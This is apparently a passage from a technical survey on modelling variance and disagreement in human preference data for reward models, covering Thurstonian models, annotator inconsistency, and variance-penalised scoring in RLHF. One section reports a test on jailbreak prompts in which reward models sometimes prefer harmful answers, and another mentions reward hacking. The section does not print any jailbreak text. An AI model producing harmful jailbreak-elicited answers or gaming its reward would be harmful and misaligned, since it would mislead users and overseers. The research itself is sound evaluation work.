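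Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave very different scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 were "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no preference to report, and 14 were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Only one seemed to be a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The researchers inferred these categories largely from the content of the exchange and did not measure what annotators were thinking. For example, they counted a conflicting score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting seems to give people nothing to have a preference about.

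Inconsistency can also shift the average rating. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this, since someone who scores most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistency does shift the average, a variance can't fully describe it, because Thurstone's model assumes that fluctuations average out to zero.

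Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of variance need different remedies. A developer should discard votes with no opinion behind them, repair a confusing question, and keep a real disagreement, but a single variance doesn't show which of these to do. A richer noise model, with extra parameters for annotators and items, might capture these differences, and they accept that such models are available. They also accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference.

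### One artificial judge

A language model that answers the same question many times resembles the single observer in Thurstone's Case I. All the answers come from one model, which doesn't remember its earlier ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used repeated questions to study the values of 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order, for 20 answers per pair. They then fitted Case III, with a mean and a variance for every outcome.

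The Thurstonian model fitted the preferences of larger language models better, and the chance of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Their evidence mostly concerns the means. Under Case III, the predicted winner is always the outcome with the higher mean, so the accuracy of these predictions does not test the variances. The same applies to *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), in which fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices across seven newer models. Mazeika and colleagues also checked their results under changes of language, spelling, phrasing, option labels and sampling temperature, but they compared only the means.

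Their way of choosing pairs is also better suited to estimating means than variances. After a random first round, the program mostly pairs outcomes that have similar estimated means and that it has compared only a few times. These pairs help determine the order of the outcomes, but as the precision calculations showed, an evenly matched pair gives almost no information about its own variance.

The order of the options also contributes to the variance. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled "A". It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging the two orders gives a 50–50 split at $3,000, even though the model answered consistently within each order.

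Suppose a language model adds a bonus b to whichever option comes first. After averaging over both orders, outcome x beats outcome y with probability

½Φ((Δ + b)/s) + ½Φ((Δ − b)/s)

where Δ is the gap between their means and s² is the variance from random sampling. This is equivalent to adding a fluctuation that is +b half the time and −b the other half, which raises the variance of the difference from s² to s² + b². If b is 1 and s² is 0.25, order accounts for 80% of the total.

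Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking "A" is how a language model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They show that averaging the answers from both orders makes the fitted model much better at predicting held-out choices. This is good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence that the language model is indifferent, because averaging would also help if position were simply a bias. They could measure how much of the variance comes from order by fitting a separate term for it to the answers they already have.

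Offering a neutral option is a more direct test of indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives from all countries equally when it had a neutral option, but ranked the countries when it did not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral. In Thurstone's terms, "equal preference" suggests equal means and "depends" suggests a large variance, but a forced choice can produce the same even split in both cases.

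The variance also depends on which conditions the researchers vary. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five language models. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but an average of 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

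In a related experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that context significantly changed one model's choices in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for temperature. A variance fitted to answers from only one of the five contexts leaves out the variation due to context, while one fitted to all five together would include it. These variances describe different sets of conditions, so neither is the language model's true variance.

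Some inconsistency may come from multiple orderings of the items rather than from noise around one set of values. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than any single ordering with random noise could produce, even after controlling for wording and order. But their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. As the three-item example showed, Case III can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so their result doesn't rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues used.

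Cycles are harder to reconcile with Case III. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If these majorities are not sampling error, no choice of variances can reproduce the cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several internally consistent orderings. Their mixture model often predicted held-out answers better than a single ordering did. Describing human answers to the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of 2.6 orderings, and describing the language models' answers took between 1 and 4.9. If they are right, a large Case III variance could mean that one language model has something like two firm, conflicting orderings. However, describing one model's comparisons of city populations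 took 4.9 orderings. Cities have only one true order by population, so the extra orderings are more likely to come from ignorance or shortcuts than from competing values.

Language models' numerical answers also conflict with a single set of values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make the person indifferent between keeping one item and exchanging it for another. That payment should equal the difference between what the person would pay for each item, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

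### Ambivalence about abortion

Political scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s. In 1995 Michael Alvarez and John Brehm used a heteroskedastic probit to study how the spread of Americans' latent opinions on abortion depended on their traits. They attributed the unequal spreads to ambivalence. People who hold conflicting values, such as a belief in a woman's right to choose and a belief that life begins at conception, would feel torn and answer less predictably.

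But a large spread can also mean that people are poorly informed. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, attributed the variability in opinions on racial policy to uncertainty, not ambivalence. The variance alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the interpretation has to come from the traits that predict the variance. The same is true of a reward model's variance. If it rises when annotators know little about a subject, it probably reflects ignorance more than taste.

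Altman and McDonald (2003) reanalyzed the abortion data with a focus on numerical accuracy, and Keele and Park (2006) with a focus on interpretation, according to R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence* page. In *Difficult Choices*, Keele and Park point out that a heteroskedastic probit is exactly equivalent to a model with constant variance and a more complicated formula for the mean. This objection applies to any yes-or-no model. Suppose 84% of people without conflicting values support legal abortion in some circumstance, against 69% of those with conflicting values. The second group may be torn, leaning just as strongly on average but with twice the spread, or moderate, leaning half as strongly with the same spread. Asking the same yes-or-no question again wouldn't settle which, because either description is compatible with any level of consistency between a person's answers.

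Graded answers can help, as graded comparisons do for a reward model, because a torn group would give many strong answers on both sides. In Keele and Park's simulations with 1,000 respondents and a correctly specified model, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time with yes-or-no answers, but 95% to 99% of the time with four ordered answers.

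## Do learned variances predict where human evaluators disagree?

Comparisons constrain a reward model's variances only weakly, and several kinds of variation can produce the same variance. A trained network might still assign its highest variances to the answers people disagree about. We can check this by asking several people to vote on each new pair of answers and seeing whether their votes split where the model predicts.

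### What a fair test needs

A single vote per pair can't show disagreement, and even four votes measure it only roughly. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, four voters will be unanimous 16% of the time. If 90% prefer it, they will split 34% of the time.

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair with a split vote gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair with a unanimous vote. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, but noise in the votes makes a perfect ranking unattainable. Suppose the whole population of evaluators would divide 60–40 on half of all pairs and 90–10 on the rest. With four votes on each pair, ranking the pairs by these true shares would give an AUROC of only 0.76.

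The pairs must also be new to the model, since a network can memorise the votes it trained on.

The most important requirement is a baseline that uses only the difference between the two means. Even without learned variances, a Bradley-Terry model predicts a close vote when the gap between two scores is small. A Gaussian reward model could therefore predict split votes quite well even if its variances were meaningless. A more informative test compares pairs with the same gap, where votes should be closer when the variances are higher. A developer could also shuffle the variances among pairs with similar gaps. If the predictions got no worse, the variances would be adding nothing to them.

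### An artificial test

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two models under the name distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance model is a Gaussian reward model trained on single votes. The categorical model gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so an answer's distribution can have two peaks. It calculates the chance that one answer beats another by adding the probabilities of all combinations in which the first has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie.

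The first test of both models used artificial items, each a number *a* between 0 and 1. When *a* is below 0.8, every judgment of the item equals *a*. When *a* is 0.8 or higher, half of the judgments equal 2*a* and half equal 0. The mean is therefore *a* for every item, but the standard deviation jumps from 0 to *a* at 0.8. The models correctly gave high variances to the items above 0.8.

This test is an easy case. An item at 0.9 wins half of its comparisons with an item at 0.1 and half with an item at 0.7, although the item at 0.7 always beats the one at 0.1. Equal variances with independent fluctuations can't produce that pattern, and each item can be compared with many others. The test shows that the method finds unequal variances when the comparisons contain clear evidence of them. Most preference datasets have two answers per prompt and contain much less evidence.

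### What does r² measure?

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on real text using the helpfulness and harmlessness votes in HH. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each kind of vote separately and on both together. If the variances reflect conflict between the two criteria, they should be larger relative to the differences between means when the model is trained on both kinds of vote.

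They measured this with a version of the explained variance, r², from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

A value near 1 indicates that answers differ much more from each other than judgments of any one answer do.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
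| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models show the expected fall. But the variance of the means in this formula is taken over all answers to all prompts, and comparisons within a prompt don't determine where that prompt's zero lies. Suppose the means have a variance of 1 within each prompt, every answer has a variance of 1, and all prompts have the same average. Then r² is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Adding a different constant to each prompt's means changes none of the predicted votes, but if these constants have a variance of 7, r² rises to 8/(8 + 1) = 0.89.

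The network shares its weights across prompts, so its constants are not completely arbitrary. But the accuracy figures suggest that 0.89 is too high to describe the votes. If r² were 0.89 within each prompt, with normal means and a common spread, the answer with the higher mean would win about 89% of votes. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data agreed with the human choice in only 72.6% of test pairs, which corresponds to an r² of about 0.42. Differences between prompts or overconfidence could explain the discrepancy.

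The two models' r² values also differ widely for the same votes (0.89 and 0.63 for helpfulness), possibly because the categorical model's training included a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which lowers r². The absolute values therefore mean little, and the fall from one dataset to another is more useful evidence.

Even the fall in r² doesn't require unequal variances. Suppose 85% of people prefer one answer for its helpfulness and 85% prefer the other for its harmlessness. When a developer merges the votes, the split is 50–50, and an equal-variance model gives both answers the same score. We can also calculate r² for a Bradley-Terry model, since its Gumbel fluctuations have a variance of 1.64. If its scores have a variance of 5, r² is 0.75. If conflicting votes halve all the scores, their variance falls to 1.25 and r² falls to 0.43. A lower r² shows that votes have become harder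 to predict, but a Bradley-Terry baseline would have shown how much of the fall required a learned variance.

The number of passes through the data may also have contributed. The models trained on one criterion went through their data twice, while the model trained on both went through once, so all three had about the same number of training steps. Training on the same votes more than once can make a model overconfident, which would raise r² for the single-criterion models.

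The conflict between criteria was also partly artificial. In the original HH data, most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests, so a network can infer from the prompt which criterion the annotator used. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This is a reasonable way to create a conflict with a known cause, but the result is about disagreement between two sets of instructions, and some of the labels came from GPT-3.5 instead of people.

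### Ranking answers by a low quantile

A second experiment tested the variances of individual answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. For each prompt, one chatbot had given a safe answer and another a harmful one. The researchers counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer. They then ranked the answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is r − 2.33s, so it penalises answers with a large spread.

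| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

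In one example, the prompt is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gives the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so the refusal scores higher at the 1st percentile.

These results are better evidence of a real signal than r² is. If the spreads were random, subtracting them would add noise to each comparison and move the rate towards 50%. Instead, the number of harmful choices fell from 57 to 38 for the mean-and-variance model and from 60 to 25 for the categorical model. An ordinary reward model chose 47 harmful answers. With 187 prompts, chance could easily explain the difference between 47 and 38, but probably not between 47 and 25.

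A variance that merely rose with the mean couldn't explain the results either. Penalising that variance would also have changed the ranking of ordinary answers, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by at most two points.

It is less obvious why the harmful answer should have the larger variance, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict just as much for the refusal, which is unhelpful but harmless. A vote between the two answers can't show which is more variable, but votes between two harmful answers or two refusals might. The more detailed of two harmful answers is both more helpful and more dangerous, so the criteria conflict. The more polite of two refusals is probably better on both criteria. A model that assumes independence would then learn a high variance for harmful answers and a low one for refusals.

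But the network may also have learned something simpler, such as a low variance for any text that looks like a standard refusal. That would help with jailbreaks whether or not people disagreed about the harmful answers. No group of people voted on these 187 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned variance measures disagreement or is only a useful warning sign.

### Several people voting on each pair

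Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Community Alignment, came much closer to a fair test in *Diverging Preferences*. They released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose developers had published only combined labels, and restored about 2,000 HelpSteer2 pairs that the developers had removed because annotators disagreed too much.

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers and could call one slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

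They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These pairs are the best test of a learned variance because strong preferences in both directions suggest a large spread, while a small gap between means is enough to explain a close vote.

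To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

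In MultiPref, people also disagreed about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with each other when classifying them. They also had no repeat votes, so they couldn't distinguish lasting preferences from indecision.

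Item-specific variances also represent disagreement about length badly, for the same reason that they couldn't explain the celebrity votes. If half of all people like long answers and half like short ones, they will disagree when comparing a long answer with a short one, but not when comparing two long answers or two short ones. Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets, and it should be represented by the correlations, which a Gaussian reward model sets to zero.

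Some of the disagreement in MultiPref may also depend on who was voting. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), two of the four votes on each pair came from crowdworkers and two from screened experts, and the two groups often disagreed about the same pair. Both groups' votes still produced the same ranking of the six chatbots in the data. A variance trained on all four votes would combine disagreement between the groups with disagreement within them.

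### Can the variances find the split votes?

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The accuracy column shows how often a model gave the higher mean to the answer an annotator chose. AUROC measures how well a model identifies strongly split pairs.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
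|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Gaussian, binary choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, graded choices | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

They also tested two large, publicly released reward models on MultiPref. Skywork's AUROC was 0.494 and Nemotron's was 0.400.

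For the models with a single score, the disagreement score was the closeness of the two answers' scores. For the Gaussian models, pairs counted as more divisive when the following quantity was lower:

|μ1 − μ2| − λ(s1 + s2)

The researchers chose the weight λ on 500 separate pairs. Because the formula contains both means and spreads, its AUROC doesn't show how much the spreads contributed. Separate results for the gap and for the spreads would have shown this.

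The baselines all scored below 0.5, so strongly split pairs tended to have larger score gaps than other pairs. This is probably because many of the other pairs contain nearly identical answers, which get similar scores and which nobody feels strongly about. A large gap shows that the answers differ noticeably, which gives people something to disagree about.

On MultiPref, treating a large gap rather than a small one as a sign of disagreement raises Nemotron's AUROC from 0.400 to 0.600, and that of the Bradley-Terry model trained on all votes from 0.438 to 0.562. The Gaussian model trained on binary choices reached 0.549, and the one trained on graded choices reached 0.615. Choosing the direction after seeing the results gives the baseline an unfair advantage, but a developer could choose it in advance on the same 500 pairs used to set λ. The difference in means alone may therefore predict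 strong disagreement on MultiPref about as well as the learned variances do.

The variances did better on HelpSteer2. Reversing the two Bradley-Terry baselines gives an AUROC of at most 0.518, compared with 0.573 and 0.582 for the Gaussian models. But if the test sets contain strongly split pairs in the usual proportions, there are only about 55 in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2. The standard error of each AUROC is then about 0.04, so the HelpSteer2 results are suggestive and the difference between the two Gaussian models is negligible.

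The Gaussian model trained on binary choices also predicted the preferred answer on MultiPref only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed the loss it used, trained a version that was as accurate as an ordinary reward model on HH, so something probably went wrong in training here. The model's low AUROC is therefore weak evidence against learned variances in general, though it does show that this loss can fail on real votes.

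### What the graded labels add

The better Gaussian model learned from how strongly annotators preferred one answer to another. Zhang and colleagues used fixed thresholds, counting a utility difference smaller than 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to match the share of annotators who gave each label.

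These fixed points set the unit of the scale. The grades can also distinguish pairs that get the same plain votes. Suppose two answers have equal means, so each is equally likely to get an annotator's plain vote. With four annotators, the chance that each answer gets at least one strong preference is 5% if the standard deviation of the difference is 1, and 56% if it is 3.

The model also allowed nonzero correlation between two answers during training. The correlation was the share of annotators who called the answers tied, multiplied by a constant of 0, 0.5 or 1 chosen on separate data. If both answers have a standard deviation of 2, half of the annotators call them tied and the constant is 1, then the correlation is 0.5 and the variance of the difference is 4, compared with 8 under zero correlation. The model can therefore fit agreement about how two similar answers compare without assigning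 a low variance to each answer.

This is a sensible way to handle near-copies, but the correlation is still an assumption that we can't check using votes on the pair. We also can't tell how much it helped, because the two Gaussian models differ in their labels and treatment of ties as well as their correlations, and the improvement could come from any of these.

The highest AUROC, 0.648, came from a model that didn't use comparisons. It learned the distribution of human ratings, from 1 to 5, for each answer, and its disagreement score was the predicted probability of a 1 multiplied by that of a 5. We would expect this result from the theory of anchor labels, because several people's ratings of one answer show their spread directly. The AUROC is about four standard errors above 0.5, which is also the clearest sign that text contains some information about disagreement.

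In practice, the disagreement scores are only modestly informative. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and a developer flags the 20% of pairs with the highest scores, an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref means that about 17% of the flagged pairs would be strongly split, compared with 11% of all pairs. On HelpSteer2, where the AUROC is 0.648, about 26% of the flagged pairs would be strongly split, compared with about 15% of all pairs.

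Zhang and colleagues tried their rating classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. They examined the 50 prompts whose answers the classifier rated most divisive. For 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and eight of the prompts were ambiguous. People could plausibly disagree in both cases. However, they didn't classify a random sample of the other prompts in the same way, so we can't tell how much better the classifier did than random selection.

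### Several reward functions instead of a variance

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward functions that rank the answers differently. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of these functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer to another, functions with 60% of the weight should rank it higher.

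A set of reward functions can represent disagreement about length, because one function can always score short answers higher while another always scores long ones higher. It also doesn't require assuming that opinions of different answers are independent or normally distributed.

The set of reward functions also needn't be large. If we drew k annotators at random and used their preferences as the reward functions, the expected squared error for a pair with true share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would therefore keep the average squared error at or below 0.01. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP. They instead use an approximate method that trains each new reward function on the errors left by the earlier ones and then adjusts all the weights.

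The identification problem remains, so pairwise votes may not be enough to determine which answer is divisive. Suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is everyone's second choice, while A and C are sharply divisive. Now suppose half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. Every pair still splits 50–50, but C is uncontroversial and B is divisive. A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions could describe either population. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to match the votes. Asking people to choose the best of all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

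They tested sets of up to eight reward functions, again based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on held-out prompts from four datasets. Two to four functions were enough for a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward function could achieve. A deterministic function predicts that everyone will prefer the answer with the higher score, so its squared error on a 60–40 vote is at least 0.4² = 0.16.

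The best deterministic function is a weak baseline, because a constant prediction of 50% has a lower average error whenever the share of annotators who chose the majority's answer averages below 75%. If that share is p for a given comparison, the deterministic function has a squared error of (1 − p)² and the constant prediction has a squared error of (p − 0.5)², so the difference is 0.75 − p. For a 60–40 vote, the errors are 0.16 and 0.01.

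| Dataset | Average majority share | Best deterministic error minus error of always predicting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | −0.09 |

An equal mixture of two reward functions that always disagree predicts 50% for every pair. On MultiPref, this mixture would beat every deterministic function even though it contains no information about people. The result for TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries, is more convincing because always predicting 50% would fail there.

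A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would have been a stronger baseline, since it predicts vote shares between 0 and 1 from a single score per response. Without that comparison, we know that a few reward functions can match votes better than a rule that doesn't account for disagreement, but we don't know whether they predict disagreement that a difference in scores would not.

Halpern and colleagues also showed that the functions rank new answers differently from each other. These differences are useful for producing varied chatbots, but they don't show that the functions correspond to groups of people, because training each function on the errors of the earlier ones tends to make them differ even without such groups.

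### Comparing whole distributions

Human ratings of single answers allow a more direct check, because the spread of ratings can be observed for each answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) makes this check with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. For each answer, its model predicts a distribution of scores that can have several peaks. The predicted distributions resembled the human ones, and those with several peaks were more common where people disagreed more. This is evidence that the predictions capture real disagreement about single answers, which votes on pairs can't test separately.

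The comparison used three simple baselines. Two gave every answer the same distribution, taken either from all the human ratings or from a single normal curve, and the third was a pointwise prediction. No baseline gave each answer its own mean while keeping the spread the same for all answers, so the comparison can't show how much learning the spread helps by itself.

A rating scale limits how much evaluators can disagree about an answer whose average rating is near either end. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer with an average rating of 4.8 can't have a variance above 0.76, while an answer with an average of 3 can have a variance of up to 4. A model that predicted only the average could therefore identify many of the answers with little disagreement. To show that it had learned more than the average, a model would need to predict which of two answers with the same average rating had the wider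 spread of ratings.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) combine several normal curves in one reward model, using separate curves to represent conflicting preferences and the variance of each curve to represent uncertainty. An answer that half of people love and half hate should then have two narrow curves, while an answer the model can't judge should have one wide curve. A Gaussian reward model has only one curve, so it would have to give both answers a large variance.

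## What happens when the variance is used to choose or train answers?

A developer with a Gaussian reward model usually applies the variance by scoring each answer on a low quantile of its latent utility instead of on its mean:

score = r + Φ⁻¹(q) × s

At q = 10%, Φ⁻¹(q) is −1.28, so the score is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. 90% of judgments of the answer should lie above this score.

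Some developers penalize variance out of caution about divisive answers. If most people love an answer and a few find it offensive, its mean may be high, but its 10% quantile will be low. Others want protection against errors in the reward model. A penalty on s will discourage reward hacking if s is large where r is unreliable. For the first aim, s should measure the spread of people's opinions, while for the second it should measure the likely error in r.

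### The same votes, a different winner

The three-item example (means of 1, 0.5 and 0, standard deviations of 3, 0.2 and 0.2) has four equivalent accounts with different variances and correlations. The table gives the 10% quantile scores under each.

| Account | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case III | −2.84 | 0.24 | −0.26 |
| Equal-variance twin, all standard deviations 3 | −2.84 | −3.34 | −3.84 |
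| Equal-variance twin, all standard deviations 2.12 | −1.72 | −2.22 | −2.72 |
| A never varies | 1.00 | −3.35 | −3.85 |

A ranks last under Case III and first under the other three accounts. A Gaussian reward model assumes zero correlation, so if it fits the votes, it will rank A last even if one of those three is true.

When a prompt has only two answers, the order can change even with zero correlation. Suppose the less popular answer's utility is always 0. The popular answer's share of the vote is then the share of its latent utilities above 0, so its 10% quantile is above 0 only if it wins more than 90% of the vote. The rule therefore picks the loser of any vote closer than 90 to 10. A model with equal variances also fits the vote perfectly, but under that model the rule always picks the winner.

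Larger sets of items are safer under Case III, but the sizes of the scores remain uncertain. In the earlier five-item example, a model with equal variances and one with rising variances gave almost identical votes. Both rank the items in the same order at the 10% quantile, but the gap between the best and worst items is 2.00 with equal variances and 1.34 with rising variances.

### Changing the unit

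Changing a prompt's arbitrary unit multiplies all its quantile scores by the same positive number, so the order of the answers doesn't change. A developer who only wants the best answer to each prompt can therefore ignore the unit.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores. In the standard method, a penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. Ideally, each answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1, and β is 1. The better answer then gets a probability of 73%. If the prompt's unit makes every score twice as large, that rises to 88%, although people's votes are the same.

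Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, avoids this problem. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the arbitrary zero and unit. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how one bad score can distort a whole group. In one example, a concise, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one wrongly scores 20, which raises the average of the four answers to 9. After standardisation, the useful answer scores −0.15 and the padded one 1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

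Penalties on the variance itself are more sensitive to the unit than quantile scores are. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a penalty by imagining an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. For a normal distribution, the worst case is

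r − s²/(2β)

where β sets the adversary's cost. They set it equal to the weight that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. A very large β gives the ordinary mean. With several reward models in place of one normal curve, a β near zero gives the lowest of their scores. They also derive r + s²/(2β) from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, so the same variance can count for or against an answer depending on the starting assumption.

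Suppose β is 1, one answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0. The penalised scores are 0.5 and 0.4. Doubling the means and standard deviations does not change the votes, but the scores become 0 and 0.8, so the second answer now has the higher score.

### Stretching the scale

Economists found a related problem in happiness surveys, which ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that the usual statistical models can't establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups have exactly equal variances. If the variances differ, stretching part of the happiness scale can reverse the order of the means without changing anyone's answer. According to their working paper, whether men have become happier relative to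 women depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a lognormal distribution.

The same thing can happen to A and B. If we replace every latent utility u with −e^(−0.12u), every vote stays the same, because the function always rises and so the larger of two utilities stays larger. The new averages are in the same order as r − 0.06s², which is 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B, so B now has the higher average. The expression r − 0.06s² is the adversarial formula with β = 8.3, so penalising the variance this way is equivalent to stretching the scale and then taking the mean.

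The stretch is fairly mild. A unit of utility one standard deviation below A's mean counts about twice as much as a unit one standard deviation above it. When the spreads are similar, reversing the order takes a far more extreme stretch. If the answer with the higher mean leads by 0.5 and the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1, a unit at the low end would have to count more than 200 times as much as one at the high end. So for many pairs of answers, no plausible change of scale would reverse the order of the means.

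*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes comparing medians instead, because stretching can't change their order. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that existing estimates only need to be reinterpreted, since the mean and median of a normal curve are the same. A's lead over B then means that A's median judgment is higher. Stretching also preserves the order of other quantiles, as long as the same stretch applies to every answer.

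The next table shows which rankings of a prompt's answers survive changes that leave all its votes the same.

| Change | Mean | 10% quantile | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all means and standard deviations | Safe | Safe | Can reverse |
| Switch to the equal-variance twin | Safe | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Stretch the scale | Can reverse | Safe | Can reverse |

### The best of many draws

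A high variance can also help an item win. Evans, Rivest and Stark (2018), in *Leading the Field*, studied independent normal items with equal means, for which every pairwise vote splits 50–50. With three or more items, the most variable one is the most likely to come first. For three items, the probability that item 1 wins is

(1/2π) × arccos(−σ1² / √((σ1² + σ2²)(σ1² + σ3²)))

If A, B and C had equal means but kept their standard deviations of 3, 0.2 and 0.2, A would come first 48.5% of the time and last equally often. B and C would each come first about 26% of the time.

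However, winning often does not prove that an item is variable. A person's first choice depends only on the differences between latent utilities, which are the same in the equal-variance twin. A would therefore win 48.5% of the time there too, but because B and C are so alike that they split the remaining votes.

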